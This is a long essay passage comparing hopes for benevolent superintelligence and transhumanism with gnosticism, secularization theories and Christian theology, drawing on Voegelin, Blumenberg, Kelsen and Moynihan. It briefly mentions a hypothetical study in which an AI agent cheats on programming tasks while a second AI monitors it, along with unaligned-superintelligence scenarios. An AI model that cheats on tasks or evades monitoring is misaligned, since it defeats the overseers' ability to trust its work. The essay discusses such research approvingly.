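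Max More, a philosopher and leading transhumanist, is a more straightforward target because he does recommend what he describes. He calls transhumanism a "eupraxsophy", a practical wisdom that denies any transcendent order. A Spanish article, *El transhumanismo como eupraxsofía, última expresión de la gnosis moderna*, uses Voegelin to argue that this openly secular outlook is an extreme version of modern gnosis. The argument makes sense within Voegelin's scheme, but it would have baffled the gnostics Jonas described, because it counts More as an extreme gnostic for rejecting what they most wanted to reach, a God beyond the world.

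Ballesteros (2021), in *The New Gnosis and the Denial of Ontological Differences*, suggests that ancient gnosticism and transhumanism might be connected because both see creation as imperfect, though transhumanists add that technology can overcome its imperfections. Calling both gnostic would make sense if contempt for the world were always what led people to remake it, but people also try to improve things they love, as parents do when they pay for an operation on a child's eyes.

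Another critical essay, VoegelinView's *Voegelin Among the Machines*, looks for the hope's origins in the twentieth century. It traces transhumanism to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who expected human minds to merge at an "Omega Point", and to Olaf Stapledon, a British novelist who imagined telepathic minds spanning the cosmos. Citing the historian George Dyson, the essay credits Stapledon with inspiring I. J. Good's idea of networking computers. Good's separate argument that machines could design better machines does not depend on telepathy or anything else in Stapledon's novels.

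### Theologians on rival salvations

In *AI*, an essay for the magazine *Modern Reformation*, the Protestant theologian Michael Horton (2026) criticizes a movement among the AI industry's leaders for retelling the Christian story of creation, fall and redemption, though he grants that for most people AI is just a tool. In the transhumanist version, the human problem is weak bodies rather than wrongdoing, and the remedy is better information and hardware rather than redemption by God. Horton calls this salvation "from the body rather than of it".

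Horton concedes that there is no direct historical link between ancient gnosticism and transhumanism, and argues only from similar doctrines. That avoids the trouble Voegelin had in tracing a line of descent. Some of the evidence is very good, such as the transhumanist activist Zoltan Istvan's declaration that "All biology is to be overcome and replaced by the synthetic."

In reply to this kind of criticism, Max More has said that transhumanists don't deny the body but want to choose its form and perhaps inhabit several bodies. Horton answers that this only makes bodies look like "suits in the wardrobe". That answer works against More, who does treat bodies as interchangeable, but not against someone who wants to keep and repair the body she has. Although Horton's title refers to AI, nearly all of the argument is about uploading, virtual reality and redesigning bodies, and almost none of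 it would apply to a machine that cured malaria.

The theologian Victoria Lorrimar (2019), in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition*, makes the concern about the body an engineering problem. Moravec thought that a person is a pattern and dismissed the rest as "mere jelly". Lorrimar sets this view against research on embodied cognition, which studies how having a body shapes thought. People speak of a warm welcome because physical affection warms them, and of prices climbing because they have watched the level rise as they filled a glass. If even abstract ideas grow out of bodily experience, a mind copied without a body might not be able to think as it did before.

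Advocates of uploading have seen this problem. Lorrimar quotes Kurzweil's view that "a reinstantiated mind will need a body", and notes that Bostrom would give uploaded people simulated bodies with the usual sensations. So Moravec's phrase doesn't represent what all of them believe, and Kurzweil is less hostile to the body than his critics suggest. Lorrimar also wants theologians to learn from roboticists what bodies contribute to intelligence, not just issue warnings.

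The Catholic Church has separate names for escaping the world and for saving oneself. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Placuit Deo* (2018), a letter to bishops that does not discuss AI, describes two modern tendencies:

- **Neo-Gnosticism** seeks a purely inward salvation and presumes to free the person from the body and the material universe.
- **Neo-Pelagianism** expects salvation from the individual's own strength or from "purely human structures". The name comes from Pelagius, a fifth-century teacher whose followers, according to the letter, thought that people needed God's grace only as outside help.

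The letter says it recalls only general features of the ancient heresies and does not judge exactly what they were, so Williams's findings about the ancient groups do little to weaken its argument. Its vocabulary also shows how odd Voegelin's was. His modern gnostics, who try to save the world by human effort, are much closer to what the letter calls Pelagian. A person who hopes that engineers will build a machine to end poverty relies on a human structure but does not reject matter.

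The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), written by theologians who advise the Vatican, draws a similar distinction between two movements. It calls transhumanism, which seeks immortality through technology, "a presumption that is both naive and arrogant", and posthumanism, which denies that there is a human form worth preserving, a kind of "escapism". Elsewhere, though, according to the Catholic news agency Agenzia SIR, it finds neo-Gnosticism and a "resentment towards real life" in both movements. Such resentment may well explain a wish to leave the body behind, but it is a strange explanation for wanting to live longer in one.

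*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's main statement on AI from January 2025, makes a different accusation, that of idolatry. Issued by two Vatican departments (Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education, 2025), it notes that some scientists and futurists expect unimaginable advances from an AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. It warns that some people are tempted to turn to AI for meaning, and calls substituting a human artifact for God idolatry (quoted in Willison, 2025). It adds that people who do this end up worshipping humanity, which becomes "enslaved to its own work" (quoted in Aleteia, 2025).

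Whether hope for a superintelligence is idolatry depends on what a person wants from it. Levandowski's church is a clear case of idolatry, but asking a superintelligence to design a drug is no more worship than asking a chemist to do it. The accusation has some force against Yudkowsky at twenty, who hoped for "the true Utopia", and much less against people who only want better medicine.

The Catholic Church evidently does not regard everyone who builds AI as a member of a rival religion, whatever its theologians think of transhumanism. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation, and the Vatican has been talking with technology companies for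 nearly a decade.

### Escaping the body and remaking the world

Suppose Anna thinks her body is a badly designed container. She saves money to have her mind uploaded and intends to spend eternity in a virtual library. She has no plans for anybody else and expects wars and poverty to continue outside. Ben likes his body and expects to die at about 85. He spends his career trying to build a superintelligence that will reorganize the world economy so that nobody is ever poor again, and he believes he has found the method.

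Anna is a gnostic as Horton and *Placuit Deo* use the word, but she lacks the main trait on Voegelin's list, the belief that human action can turn a wretched world into a good one. Ben has that trait and also believes he knows how to bring about the change, but the criticism in Horton's essay doesn't apply to him.

Their plans also face different objections. A Christian might tell Anna that the body is good and part of who she is, and Lorrimar might ask her what she would think with. Neither point would trouble Ben. The objections that matter to his plan are that his method might fail, that he might be wrong about what poor people want, and that a machine able to reorganize the whole economy would give someone enormous power. Anna could accept all of these and still go ahead with her library.

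Real authors rarely fit these types exactly, but some come close. Moravec is close to Anna in his "mere jelly" passage, and he relied on evolution rather than on a plan for saving humanity. Alexander, who wants to protect what people value against competition, is close to Ben.

O'Connor moves from the hope of escaping the body to the hope of perfecting the world within two sentences. He asks what could better show a revolt against the human condition than uploading, then what could be more gnostic than the belief that special knowledge can "fix a world otherwise perceived as fundamentally flawed". Each description fits some people. But evidence that some technologists despise the body does not show that others expect to perfect the world, and a reader could easily come away thinking it does.

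### The six traits applied to three texts

Voegelin's six traits allow a closer comparison than the word "gnostic" does. The table applies them to Kurzweil's work, Alexander's essay and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. "Yes" means the author has the trait in roughly Voegelin's sense, and "partly" means the author has a weaker version or qualifies it heavily.

| Trait | Kurzweil | Alexander | Amodei |
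|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfaction with the present | Yes. He calls biological bodies "frail and subject to a myriad of failure modes". | Yes. Fish farmers ruin their own lake, and arms races work the same way. | Yes. He wants to end most cancer and infectious disease. |
| The world itself is badly organized | Partly. Bodies are poor designs, but the evolution that made them leads to something better. | Yes. Competition ruins things even when nobody is wicked. | No. Slow cells and slow trials are obstacles to work around. |
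| Salvation from evil is possible | Partly. People will live as long as they want, but the new age is "neither utopian nor dystopian". | Yes. A Gardener "over the entire universe" could end the traps. | Partly. Most disease could go, but he is less sure about poverty and peace. |
| The order of being will change within history | Yes. Intelligence fills the universe and wakes up "dumb" matter. | Yes. To "kill God" is to end the rule of blind forces. | Partly. People live to 150, perhaps longer, but politics continues. |
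| Human action brings the change about | Partly. People build the machines, but the trend is what makes success certain. | Yes. Someone has to build the Gardener. | Yes. Good outcomes in politics depend on people fighting for them. |
| The author has the method and proclaims it | Yes. He has a law of accelerating returns and a date for the singularity. | Partly. He names the solution but has no way to build it, and what people raise to power "might be Moloch". | No. He dislikes talk of AI leaders as "a prophet leading their people to salvation". |

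Alexander matches the list best, with five clear traits and part of the sixth. Kurzweil has three clear traits and Amodei two. Most critics would expect a different order, since Kurzweil is their favourite example and Alexander hardly appears in their essays. Alexander ranks above Kurzweil because Voegelin's traits describe people who want to remake the world, and none of the traits concerns the body. A critic who objects to Kurzweil's views on the body needs a different list.

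Several of the table's entries are open to dispute. Someone who thinks a lifespan of about 80 years is part of the order of being would give Amodei a clear "yes" for the fourth trait. Someone who takes Kurzweil's "neither utopian nor dystopian" as a polite disclaimer would give Kurzweil a clear "yes" for the third. But no reasonable reading makes Amodei resemble Alexander on the second trait, because Alexander treats the way the world works as the enemy, while Amodei describes it as a set of delays.

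Technical safety research has fewer of the traits than any of the three. Suppose researchers give an AI agent a hundred programming tasks on which it could cheat, have a second AI monitor it, and report how often the monitor catches it. They are dissatisfied because the monitor misses some of the cheating, but Voegelin granted that practically everyone is dissatisfied. They need no opinion on whether the world is badly organized, they don't offer to save anybody from it, and the method they have is only for detecting cheating.

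### Vaccination and the abolition of slavery

Voegelin's traits also fit some reforms that hardly anyone regrets. The people who set out to eradicate smallpox were dissatisfied with a world that contained it. They believed that people could be saved from it, within history and through human effort. They also had a method, vaccination, which they proclaimed from village to village. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated. Only the second trait, the belief that the world is poorly organized, is clearly missing, and a campaigner could easily have believed that of a world in which infants caught smallpox.

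Abolitionists match a slightly different set of features. William Lloyd Garrison, an American campaigner, called the US Constitution "an agreement with hell" because it protected slavery, so he thought the evil lay in how society was organized and not just in a few cruel owners. He also believed that people could end it, within history, by their own action. But abolitionists didn't rely on special knowledge. They had a moral argument that anyone could follow, and they wanted as many people as possible to hear it.

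A follower of Voegelin could answer that vaccination and abolition fit the traits only if the traits are read too loosely. The third trait is about salvation from the evil of the world, but the vaccinators promised to save people only from smallpox. Few abolitionists said that ending slavery would end injustice.

That answer is correct, but a reading of the traits strict enough to exclude the vaccinators also excludes most of Amodei's essay, since he too wants to remove particular diseases and says that much will remain to be done. A looser reading that includes Amodei would include the vaccinators as well. A critic can choose either reading but has to apply it to both Amodei and the vaccinators. The strict reading still leaves Alexander's Gardener open to criticism.

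Some critics seem to accept the loose reading. *Natural Difference. Transhumanism and the Gnostic Myth of Equality* (2025) applies the idea of modern gnosticism to both egalitarian ideologies and transhumanism. Ballesteros thinks "gender ideology" partly anticipated transhumanist thinking. These writers are consistent, but if the wish for more equality can be gnostic, we learn little about AI when they call the hope for aligned AI gnostic. The label places that hope on one side of an old dispute about how far people should accept the world as it is.

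*The Pneumopathic Genesis of Human Enhancement* goes further and applies Voegelin's term "pneumopathology", a disease of the spirit, to the transhumanist view of enhancement. This diagnosis is hard to answer, because a transhumanist who objects can always look like a patient who does not know he is ill. The same diagnosis could also have been applied to people who gave vaccines.

### Telling reform from salvation

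The critics accept some kinds of improvement, so they need a way to distinguish reform from a bid for salvation. They suggest several, mostly in passing.

Bentz separates "modest improvements in cognition, physical abilities, or even longevity" from the attempt to transcend human nature, but it is hard to say what counts as modest. Amodei notes that average life expectancy nearly doubled during the twentieth century, and argues that doubling it again would continue the trend. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of the earlier gain came from preventing the deaths of children, whereas a lifespan of 150 would require slowing ageing itself. Still, even the earlier gain would not have seemed a modest prediction in 1900.

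The size of an enhancement may not matter to Bentz, who adds that even the most radical enhancements would leave people finite. If so, no enhancement crosses the line. Only a belief about an enhancement could, such as the belief that it will turn people into gods. It is reasonable to criticize that belief, but the criticism gives no reason to avoid the technology.

The International Theological Commission says people have "the capacity to give new form to the natural order", as long as they act "in accordance with its own laws". Vaccination clearly meets this condition. If the laws are those of physics and biology, a superintelligence meets it too, because no working machine can break them. If the laws concern what God intends human beings to be, the condition might exclude a good deal, but applying it requires knowing what God intends. Voegelin's order of being raised the same difficulty.

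The theologians' main criterion is that salvation is a gift. They write that humanity needs "a saving relationship" and not an evolutionary leap. For Christians this is clear and quite useful, because no drug can reconcile anyone with God and it is a mistake to expect one to. Christians can still want nearly everything in Amodei's essay, provided they look for salvation elsewhere. The criterion doesn't help non-Christians much, because it assumes that salvation can be found elsewhere.

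The Commission's remarks about the dead offer a more widely usable criterion. The Commission rejects any idea of progress that tramples "over the corpses of the defeated", and holds that history cannot reach fulfilment "without justice for the victims". If nobody were ill, poor or afraid by 2100, that would be wonderful for the people alive then, but it would do nothing for a woman who died on a slave ship in 1750.

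Reformers pass this test easily because they don't claim to make up for past wrongs. Garrison, for example, wanted to free people enslaved in his own time. Saying that a coming age will complete history, or make all the earlier suffering worthwhile, is a much larger claim, and an atheist can object to it as strongly as a religious believer can. Amodei doesn't make it. Moravec suggests that future minds could simulate the dead, which would at least offer them something, but bringing back a murdered woman is not the same as doing her justice.

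One way to apply the test is to ask what a hopeful text says would still be wrong if its plan worked. A vaccinator could have given a very long list. Amodei gives a fairly long one, which includes dictators and the question of what people will do with their lives when machines do most of the work. Kurzweil's is shorter, although he expects people to keep their destructive inclinations. Alexander says little about what would remain wrong once a Gardener with the right values was in charge.

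A second difference between reform and salvation is that people can usually reverse a reform. A government can withdraw a vaccine that turns out to be harmful, and voters can repeal a bad law. The Gardener would have to be too strong for anyone to remove, because otherwise competition would start again. The kind of certainty Voegelin feared is most dangerous in an irreversible plan like this one. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal included a way for the AI to shut itself down, but the AI itself would work out whether people wanted that, so the safeguard would be only as reliable as the AI it was meant to check.

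## Whether modern hopes are borrowed theology

Geraci compares modern hopes with Jewish and Christian apocalypses, and Voegelin compares them with gnosticism. Both assume a version of the secularization thesis, the claim that modern ideas such as progress are religious ideas with God removed.

In everyday use, "secularization" means that religion matters less than it used to, which few people dispute. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg (1983) separates this from a much bolder claim of the form "B is the secularized A". Someone might say that the modern work ethic is secularized monastic discipline, or that world revolution is the secularized end of the world. Blumenberg's examples also include the president of West Germany as a secularized monarch, which suggests that such claims are easy to make. To support one, a critic has to show that B came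 from A and would make little sense without it.

### Schmitt and Löwith on secularized theology

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, made this kind of claim about politics in 1922, when he argued that every important concept in the modern theory of the state is a secularized theological concept. A sovereign who can set the law aside in an emergency, for example, resembles a God who can suspend the laws of nature to work a miracle. Robert Wallace, who translated Blumenberg, notes that Schmitt used the idea of secularization to make the state look legitimate, whereas most later writers used it to make modern ideas look illegitimate.

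Blumenberg thought the absolute state arose in response to religious conflict, without anyone needing to copy it from theology. In his account, rival churches within one country each claimed absolute truth after the Reformation, and the country could not survive their quarrel. Rulers therefore claimed absolute authority over both sides and redirected the hostility towards other countries.

In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith applied the secularization thesis to progress, arguing that modern interpretations of history are Christian in origin and anti-Christian in result. His conference paper *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History* gives a shorter version of the argument.

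The ancient Greeks, he says, saw history as part of a natural world in which everything grows and decays, and no Greek thinker asked what history as a whole was for. The historian Polybius thought that constitutions replace one another in a fixed cycle, so a careful observer could predict what a state would turn into, though perhaps not when. When the Roman general Scipio destroyed Carthage, he remarked that Rome would one day meet the same fate, and Polybius admired him for saying so.

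The Hebrew prophets and the Christians expected God to bring history to a goal. As late as 1681, the French bishop Bossuet described history as governed by providence, in an account that ran from the creation to Charlemagne. Voltaire continued from Charlemagne in 1756. He replaced God's will with human will and reason, but he still expected history to lead to some future fulfilment. Löwith concludes that people who believe in progress "are still Jews and Christians", whatever they call themselves.

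The contrast with the Greeks is the best part of this argument. The Greeks invented a great deal but built no philosophy of history on their inventions, which is odd if belief in progress came simply from noticing improvements. But Löwith reaches his conclusion by elimination. He thinks there may be only two basic ways to understand history, as a cycle or as movement towards a goal, so a view that isn't Greek has to be biblical. That overlooks people who think that life has improved for a few centuries and could go on improving, and who have no opinion about where history ends.

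Löwith was not trying to bring anyone back to church. According to Wallace, his later writings increasingly favoured the cyclical universe of the Stoics.

### Blumenberg on progress and reoccupation

Blumenberg criticized the secularization thesis at a philosophy congress in 1962 and then at length in his book, first published in German in 1966. He objects that progress and the Christian eschaton are too different for one to have turned into the other, because God brings about the Last Judgment from outside history, while progress comes from what people do within it. He also says that for most of the Christian era people feared the final events more than they hoped for them, and that this fear gave them little reason to start work on a better future. This counts against a reply Löwith might make, that both involve hope.

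He has another explanation for the origin of the idea of progress. In the seventeenth century, researchers found that they could get beyond Aristotle by sharing a method and cooperating over long periods. Meanwhile, writers and artists stopped treating ancient works as models that nobody could equal. Others then extended the idea to technology and society. Progress in this sense is a fairly modest idea, that people have improved some things by their own efforts and could improve more, with no guarantee that they will.

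If the original idea of progress was as modest as Blumenberg says, he has to explain why its most famous advocates claimed so much more. Hegel, Marx and Comte said that history as a whole had to develop in a certain way, not just that things could improve.

He answers with the concept of reoccupation, in which people use a new idea to answer an old question after they stop believing the religious answer. Christianity had explained all of history, from the creation to the Last Judgment, so Europeans came to expect an explanation of that scope. Philosophers who no longer believed the Christian explanation still felt obliged to provide one. The idea they had was progress, an observation about science and literature, which they stretched into a law for the whole human race. People soon stopped believing the law, and its failure discredited the original observation too.

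Suppose a village priest settles disputes about land. He leaves, and the villagers start taking their disputes to the schoolteacher, who knows no land law and decides them badly. She has taken over one of the priest's jobs, but that doesn't make her a secularized priest, and her arithmetic lessons are as good as before. The villagers should stop asking her about land. Blumenberg thinks we should treat progress in roughly this way, keeping the idea but being much more suspicious of the question about history as a whole.

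Christianity had likewise taken over questions from Greek philosophy. Early Christian writers claimed that Christ had answered all the philosophers' questions, and came to describe eternal life as the contemplation of God, which Blumenberg calls "a philosopher's bliss". They also accused the philosophers of theft. Ambrose, bishop of Milan, asked where the Stoics could have learned that the universe exists for human beings, if not from scripture. If taking over an older question makes an idea illegitimate, much of Christian theology is illegitimate too.

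Despite their quarrel, Löwith and Blumenberg both think that nobody would have written a philosophy of history without Christianity. They disagree about what remains of progress once we drop the claim about history as a whole. Blumenberg seems to be right here, because someone with no view about the meaning of history can still measure whether fewer children die. But Löwith could argue, without accusing anyone of stealing Christian ideas, that the Bible made Europeans more inclined to look to the future. Blumenberg's arguments about who owns an idea do little against that weaker claim.

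Reoccupation is also hard to test. After the fact, a historian can label any modest claim authentic and any extravagant one a reoccupation. People may also wonder where history is going because they have grandchildren, whether or not Christian theology shaped their culture. Blumenberg admits that such questions may come from a deeper human interest, though he says this is much harder to demonstrate than a question's survival over a few centuries.

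### Blumenberg's reversal of Voegelin

Voegelin described the modern age as the growth of gnosticism. Blumenberg later described it as the age that overcame gnosticism, after Christianity had tried and failed.

His account begins with the problem of evil. Some ancient gnostics explained evil by saying that a lesser god had made the world and that the true God would rescue people from it. Augustine needed a Creator who was also the Saviour, so he blamed evil on human sin. That protected God's goodness, but late medieval theologians then emphasized God's power so strongly that the old problem came back. They taught that the world is as it is only because God willed it, that he could have willed something different, and that he saves people by a grace they can't earn. Such a God is nearly as remote as the gnostics' God, and people can't rely on the world he made.

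In Blumenberg's account, the modern response was "self-assertion". People stopped counting on the world having been arranged for their benefit and set out to discover what they could make of it, "even if there is no God". Science and technology are part of this project. Styfhals (2019), in *No Spiritual Investment in the World*, explains that for Blumenberg the world regained its meaning because people invested effort in it and changed it.

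Voegelin and Blumenberg disagree partly because they define "gnosticism" differently. Voegelin uses it for the attempt to remake the world, and Blumenberg uses it for the belief that the world is bad and salvation lies elsewhere. But they also disagree about why people try to change the world. Voegelin thinks they are revolting against the order of being. Blumenberg thinks they want to make the only world they have safer, which is a far better explanation of why people vaccinate others.

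Williams found that the ancient texts disagree about whether the world is bad, which is a problem for Blumenberg's historical account as well as Voegelin's. But Blumenberg relies less on the ancient evidence. His argument can start from a few thinkers who separated the Creator from the Saviour, and it doesn't require them to have passed anything down to Marx.

### Kelsen's reply to Voegelin

The jurist Hans Kelsen thought the whole search for hidden religion was a mistake. In 1954 he wrote *A New Science of Politics*, a long reply to his former student Voegelin that stayed unpublished until 2004. Kelsen argues there that a doctrine without a transcendent God is not a religion, and that people who call it one misreport what it teaches.

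Kelsen's main case is Marx. Voegelin had written that Marx, following the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, wanted man to realize "that he himself is God". Kelsen replies that Feuerbach and Marx taught that there is no God and that human beings invented him in their own image, so man can't be God either. Marx concluded that people have to improve their lives through their own work because no higher power will do it. A reader who knew Marx only from Voegelin's description would take him for a mystic and might never learn that he considered religion a harmful illusion.

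Kelsen concedes that communism looks strikingly like the Jewish and Christian story of a paradise lost and regained, and that Marx may have been unconsciously influenced by it. He still calls the likeness a "surface analogy". Marx predicted communism from what he took to be a law of social development, much as an astronomer predicts an eclipse. Kelsen suspects that the law came from wishful thinking, but even a bad prediction should be judged on the evidence.

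Kelsen later expanded the reply into a book, *Secular Religion*, but withdrew it shortly before publication in the 1960s. It appeared in 2012. According to Arnold (2013), in *Does the political order need a spiritual foundation?*, Voegelin explained the withdrawal by saying he had warned Kelsen, partly through mutual friends, that the book would damage Kelsen's reputation. Arnold considers this explanation certainly wrong. He finds it more plausible that Kelsen had come to doubt part of his own argument, as Kelsen's biographer reported.

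Kelsen's book gives a good example of how the search for religious parallels goes wrong. Thomas Hobbes wanted to design a state that would not collapse into civil war. Voegelin took this as an attempt to bring history to a stop, like the final condition in a religious story. Kelsen found in the text that Hobbes wanted a government to last as long as human arrangements can.

Kelsen also suggests that Voegelin says "gnosis" when he means heresy, any departure from correct belief. Arnold thinks this explains why Voegelin hardly tried to prove that gnostic ideas are politically dangerous, since the danger of heresy is obvious to an orthodox believer. But even "heretic" fits Joachim of Fiore badly. Riedl (2013), in *Modernita ako imanentizácia eschatónu*, points out that Joachim advised popes and submitted his writings to the church's judgment. Joachim also attacked the Albigensians, a medieval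 sect often classed as gnostic, for wanting to escape the body.

Kelsen's definition of religion is too narrow, because rituals and a community of believers can make a movement resemble a religion without any god. Arnold notes that Comte founded an atheist "positive religion" modelled closely on the Catholic Church, and that communist states such as North Korea have obvious religious traits. A doctrine also does not become scientific just because its author says it is. Another critic, in *Kelsen, Secular Religion, and the Problem of Transcendence* (2015), argues that Kelsen attacked only one idea of transcendence and left room for others.

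Kelsen's definition of religion is much narrower than the one Geraci took from Chidester, under which people can be religious simply by working out what it means to be human. The hope for uploading is religious under Geraci's definition but not Kelsen's, though the two men could agree on every fact about what Moravec wrote. Kelsen's complaint about misreporting holds under either definition, because we should describe a doctrine's claims accurately before we classify it.

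### Omnipotence and unaligned AI

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who has worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, applied Blumenberg's argument to AI in his essay for Noema. He wrote it after a leadership crisis at OpenAI, when commentators were describing a "religious schism" between people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down. Moynihan believes the risks of AI are real and says he does not want to undermine work on AI safety. He wants to find out which parts of the debate come from evidence and which come from old expectations.

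His most interesting parallel concerns God's power. Medieval philosophers influenced by Aristotle tended to describe a universe in which everything has a reason to be as it is. Theologians of the Islamic Ashʿarite school, and later Christians such as the fourteenth-century Franciscan William of Ockham, objected that this limited God, who could have made everything differently. To defend God's freedom, they imagined what he might do with it. Ockham argued, for instance, that God could make a person see a star that no longer existed.

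These theologians distinguished God's ordered power from his absolute power. Ordered power covers what God actually does, which includes keeping the laws of nature and acting morally. Absolute power covers everything he could do. Moynihan compares the two with an aligned and an unaligned superintelligence. In both debates people imagine a being of enormous power and realize that power alone doesn't make it good. A modern example is the "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Some historians think Descartes looked for a truth he could not doubt, "I think, therefore I am", because he was troubled by the idea of a God who could deceive him about anything else.

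The likeness is real, but the theologians and the AI researchers are in very different positions. Believers trusted God to keep to the order he had chosen, and could do nothing if he did not. Engineers have to produce the machine's good behaviour themselves, and can test, imperfectly, whether they have succeeded. Ockham's God could do anything that did not involve a contradiction, while a superintelligence would also have physical limits, such as its need for electricity. The theologians worked from the concept of God, but AI researchers can examine an actual system and may find that the worry was mistaken or that they should have worried more.

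In Blumenberg's history, fear of an unlimited God pushed Europeans into science and technology, and some Europeans now fear that technology will produce another power they can't predict or control. Moynihan does not draw this odd consequence of the parallel.

### A final answer to history

Moynihan finds a second inheritance in the hopes of some people who worry about AI. They seem to expect that an aligned superintelligence, knowing practically everything, would give the best answer to every problem or at least end disagreement. History would then more or less end, as in the Christian expectation of a thousand happy years. Some also want humanity to fill the universe with conscious life. Christians once believed that God had already filled it, since a full universe seemed better than an empty one. Because astronomers have found nobody out there, filling it has become a goal for humans.

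He calls this overstretching, in Blumenberg's sense. A reasonable idea, that a well-made AI could do a great deal of good, has to take the place of a religious promise. To show how such promises linger, Moynihan cites the atheist Bertrand Russell, who lamented that the universe will eventually run down and all human achievement will vanish. Moynihan thinks Russell could feel cheated of eternity only because some part of him still expected it. That may be true of Russell, but people also grieve the loss of things nobody promised would last forever, such as a favourite café.

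Moynihan's main objection to a final answer is that people correct their values over time and need to be able to keep doing so. Locking an AI into today's values would preserve our mistakes. An AI locked into the values of 1700 would presumably have protected slavery. Moynihan also quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's remark that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together", so even a perfect adviser could not spare us every painful choice.

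This is a strong argument against a permanent settlement, but he doesn't name anyone who wants one. Of the writers discussed earlier, it applies best to Alexander, whose Gardener would rule the universe and could not be removed. Yudkowsky saw the danger in 2004, and his plan to extrapolate people's wishes was meant to avoid freezing the values of the day. But a machine would still work out humanity's better judgment, while Moynihan wants people to reach it by arguing with one another. Amodei expects political arguments to go on much as before.

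### Apocalypse and extinction

In his book *X-Risk* (2020), Moynihan argued that the idea of human extinction is modern and differs sharply from the religious apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe: the wicked lose and the dead receive justice. Extinction, he writes, brings "only the ending of sense". It ends the moral order because the universe carries on without the beings who cared about right and wrong.

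Yudkowsky describes an extinction of this kind, in which a machine covers the solar system in tiny smiley faces that mean nothing to it. A religious reader of Revelation would find no consolation in this outcome, since no one is judged or saved and the dead did nothing to deserve their deaths.

The distinction weakens any reading that treats the hope for AI and the fear of it as two halves of one apocalypse. The hope can be apocalyptic in the proper sense if someone expects the machine to put everything right. The fear of extinction lacks the judgment that made the ancient texts worth reading to people in trouble. A critic could answer that many people hold both and present them as a single choice between salvation and ruin. That describes their rhetoric fairly, but it doesn't make extinction a judgment.

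Moynihan no longer thinks people always keep the two ideas cleanly separate. He ended *X-Risk* by considering whether intelligence has a cosmic duty to triumph over nature, and he now thinks he may have overstretched a sound idea. The admission is persuasive because it counts against his own book. Few people knew the history of these ideas better than he did, so it also suggests that knowing the history gives little protection against overstretching them.

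### What each thinker would conclude about a benevolent superintelligence

Only Moynihan wrote about superintelligence. The conclusions given here for the other four are inferences from what they said about other things.

Schmitt would probably have recognised the Gardener as a sovereign with the powers of God, and he might not have minded the resemblance. He would have wanted to know who decides in an emergency, the machine or the people who built it. Styfhals notes that Schmitt also valued the state as a force that holds back the end of the world, so Schmitt might have preferred a government strong enough to stop the project.

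Löwith would almost certainly have called the hope secularized eschatology, in Amodei as well as Kurzweil, because he counted even people who look forward to "a better world" among the heirs of the prophets. His verdict is therefore predictable and not very informative. He also admired Polybius for teaching people to remember in a moment of triumph that their luck could turn, and that lesson is more useful than the verdict to anyone running an AI company.

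Blumenberg would have divided the hope into parts. Using AI to cure diseases is self-assertion, which he would have had no reason to object to. Kurzweil's claim that intelligence is bound to fill the universe answers the question about history as a whole, so it is a reoccupation. The Gardener is harder to classify. Building it sounds like self-assertion, but it would then look after people as providence once did, and they would have given up looking after themselves. Blumenberg would probably have regarded that as a step backwards.

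Kelsen would have denied that the hope is a religion, since it involves a machine and no transcendent God. He would have treated Kurzweil's law as he treated Marx's, as a prediction that might be wrong. Levandowski's church would have been an awkward case for him, because its members set out to worship something engineers would build. But he would also have questioned the word "benevolent", because he held that we can establish scientifically whether a means serves an end, but not which ultimate ends are right. A superintelligence might therefore be extremely good at getting people what they want and still be unable to prove scientifically that they ought to want it.

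Moynihan says he wants aligned AI to help people see themselves differently and keep history going, in a world that is "survivable rather than solved". This suggests he would welcome Amodei's cures but refuse Alexander's Gardener, even if the Gardener's values were exactly his own.

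## How those who hope for a benevolent superintelligence answer the charge of religion

People who hope for a benevolent superintelligence have usually heard the comparison with religion as a joke, "the rapture of the nerds". In the rapture, as many American Protestants picture it, Christ lifts believers bodily out of the world and leaves everyone else behind.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that the joke makes the subject look illegitimate before anyone has examined the arguments. He also thought critics confuse two predictions. In one, machines surpass people and may destroy them. In the other, people enhance themselves and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. The distinction is useful, but it leaves out the hope that aligned AI will surpass people and help them overcome these problems.

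### What Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Amodei deny

Yudkowsky denied the charge most flatly in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist Horgan. Asked whether he was religious in any way, he said no, and added that humanity should treat religion like any other mistake, by saying "Oops" and getting on with life. But Geraci called his subjects religious even though most of them also rejected God.

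Yudkowsky concedes more when he writes about groups. His essay *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007) starts from a report that Wikipedia's top administrators had become obsessed with banning their critics. He argues that people readily form in-groups and turn on outsiders, so any cause can become cultish, whether it is wise or foolish. He also warns against taking comfort when a group lacks one typical feature of cults, such as depriving members of sleep, because it can lack that feature and still be a cult.

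Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, the Sequences, drew many people into what became the rationalist community. Several people interviewed for Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* thought the essays "create the raw material for a cult". According to the article, Yudkowsky has little interest in running a cult and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

Bostrom, writing in 2003 for the World Transhumanist Association, which he co-founded, denied that transhumanism is a religion. He allowed that it might serve some of the same functions, such as giving people a sense of purpose, and Geraci would agree. Bostrom saw the difference in the method, since transhumanists rely on science and want their dreams to come true in this world. He noted that religious institutions used to be the ones concerned with very long life, unfading bliss and godlike intelligence,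 and that transhumanists now discuss these as things engineering might achieve. Voegelin would have read this as an admission, because he objected to exactly this attempt to bring about in this world, by human effort, what religion promises.

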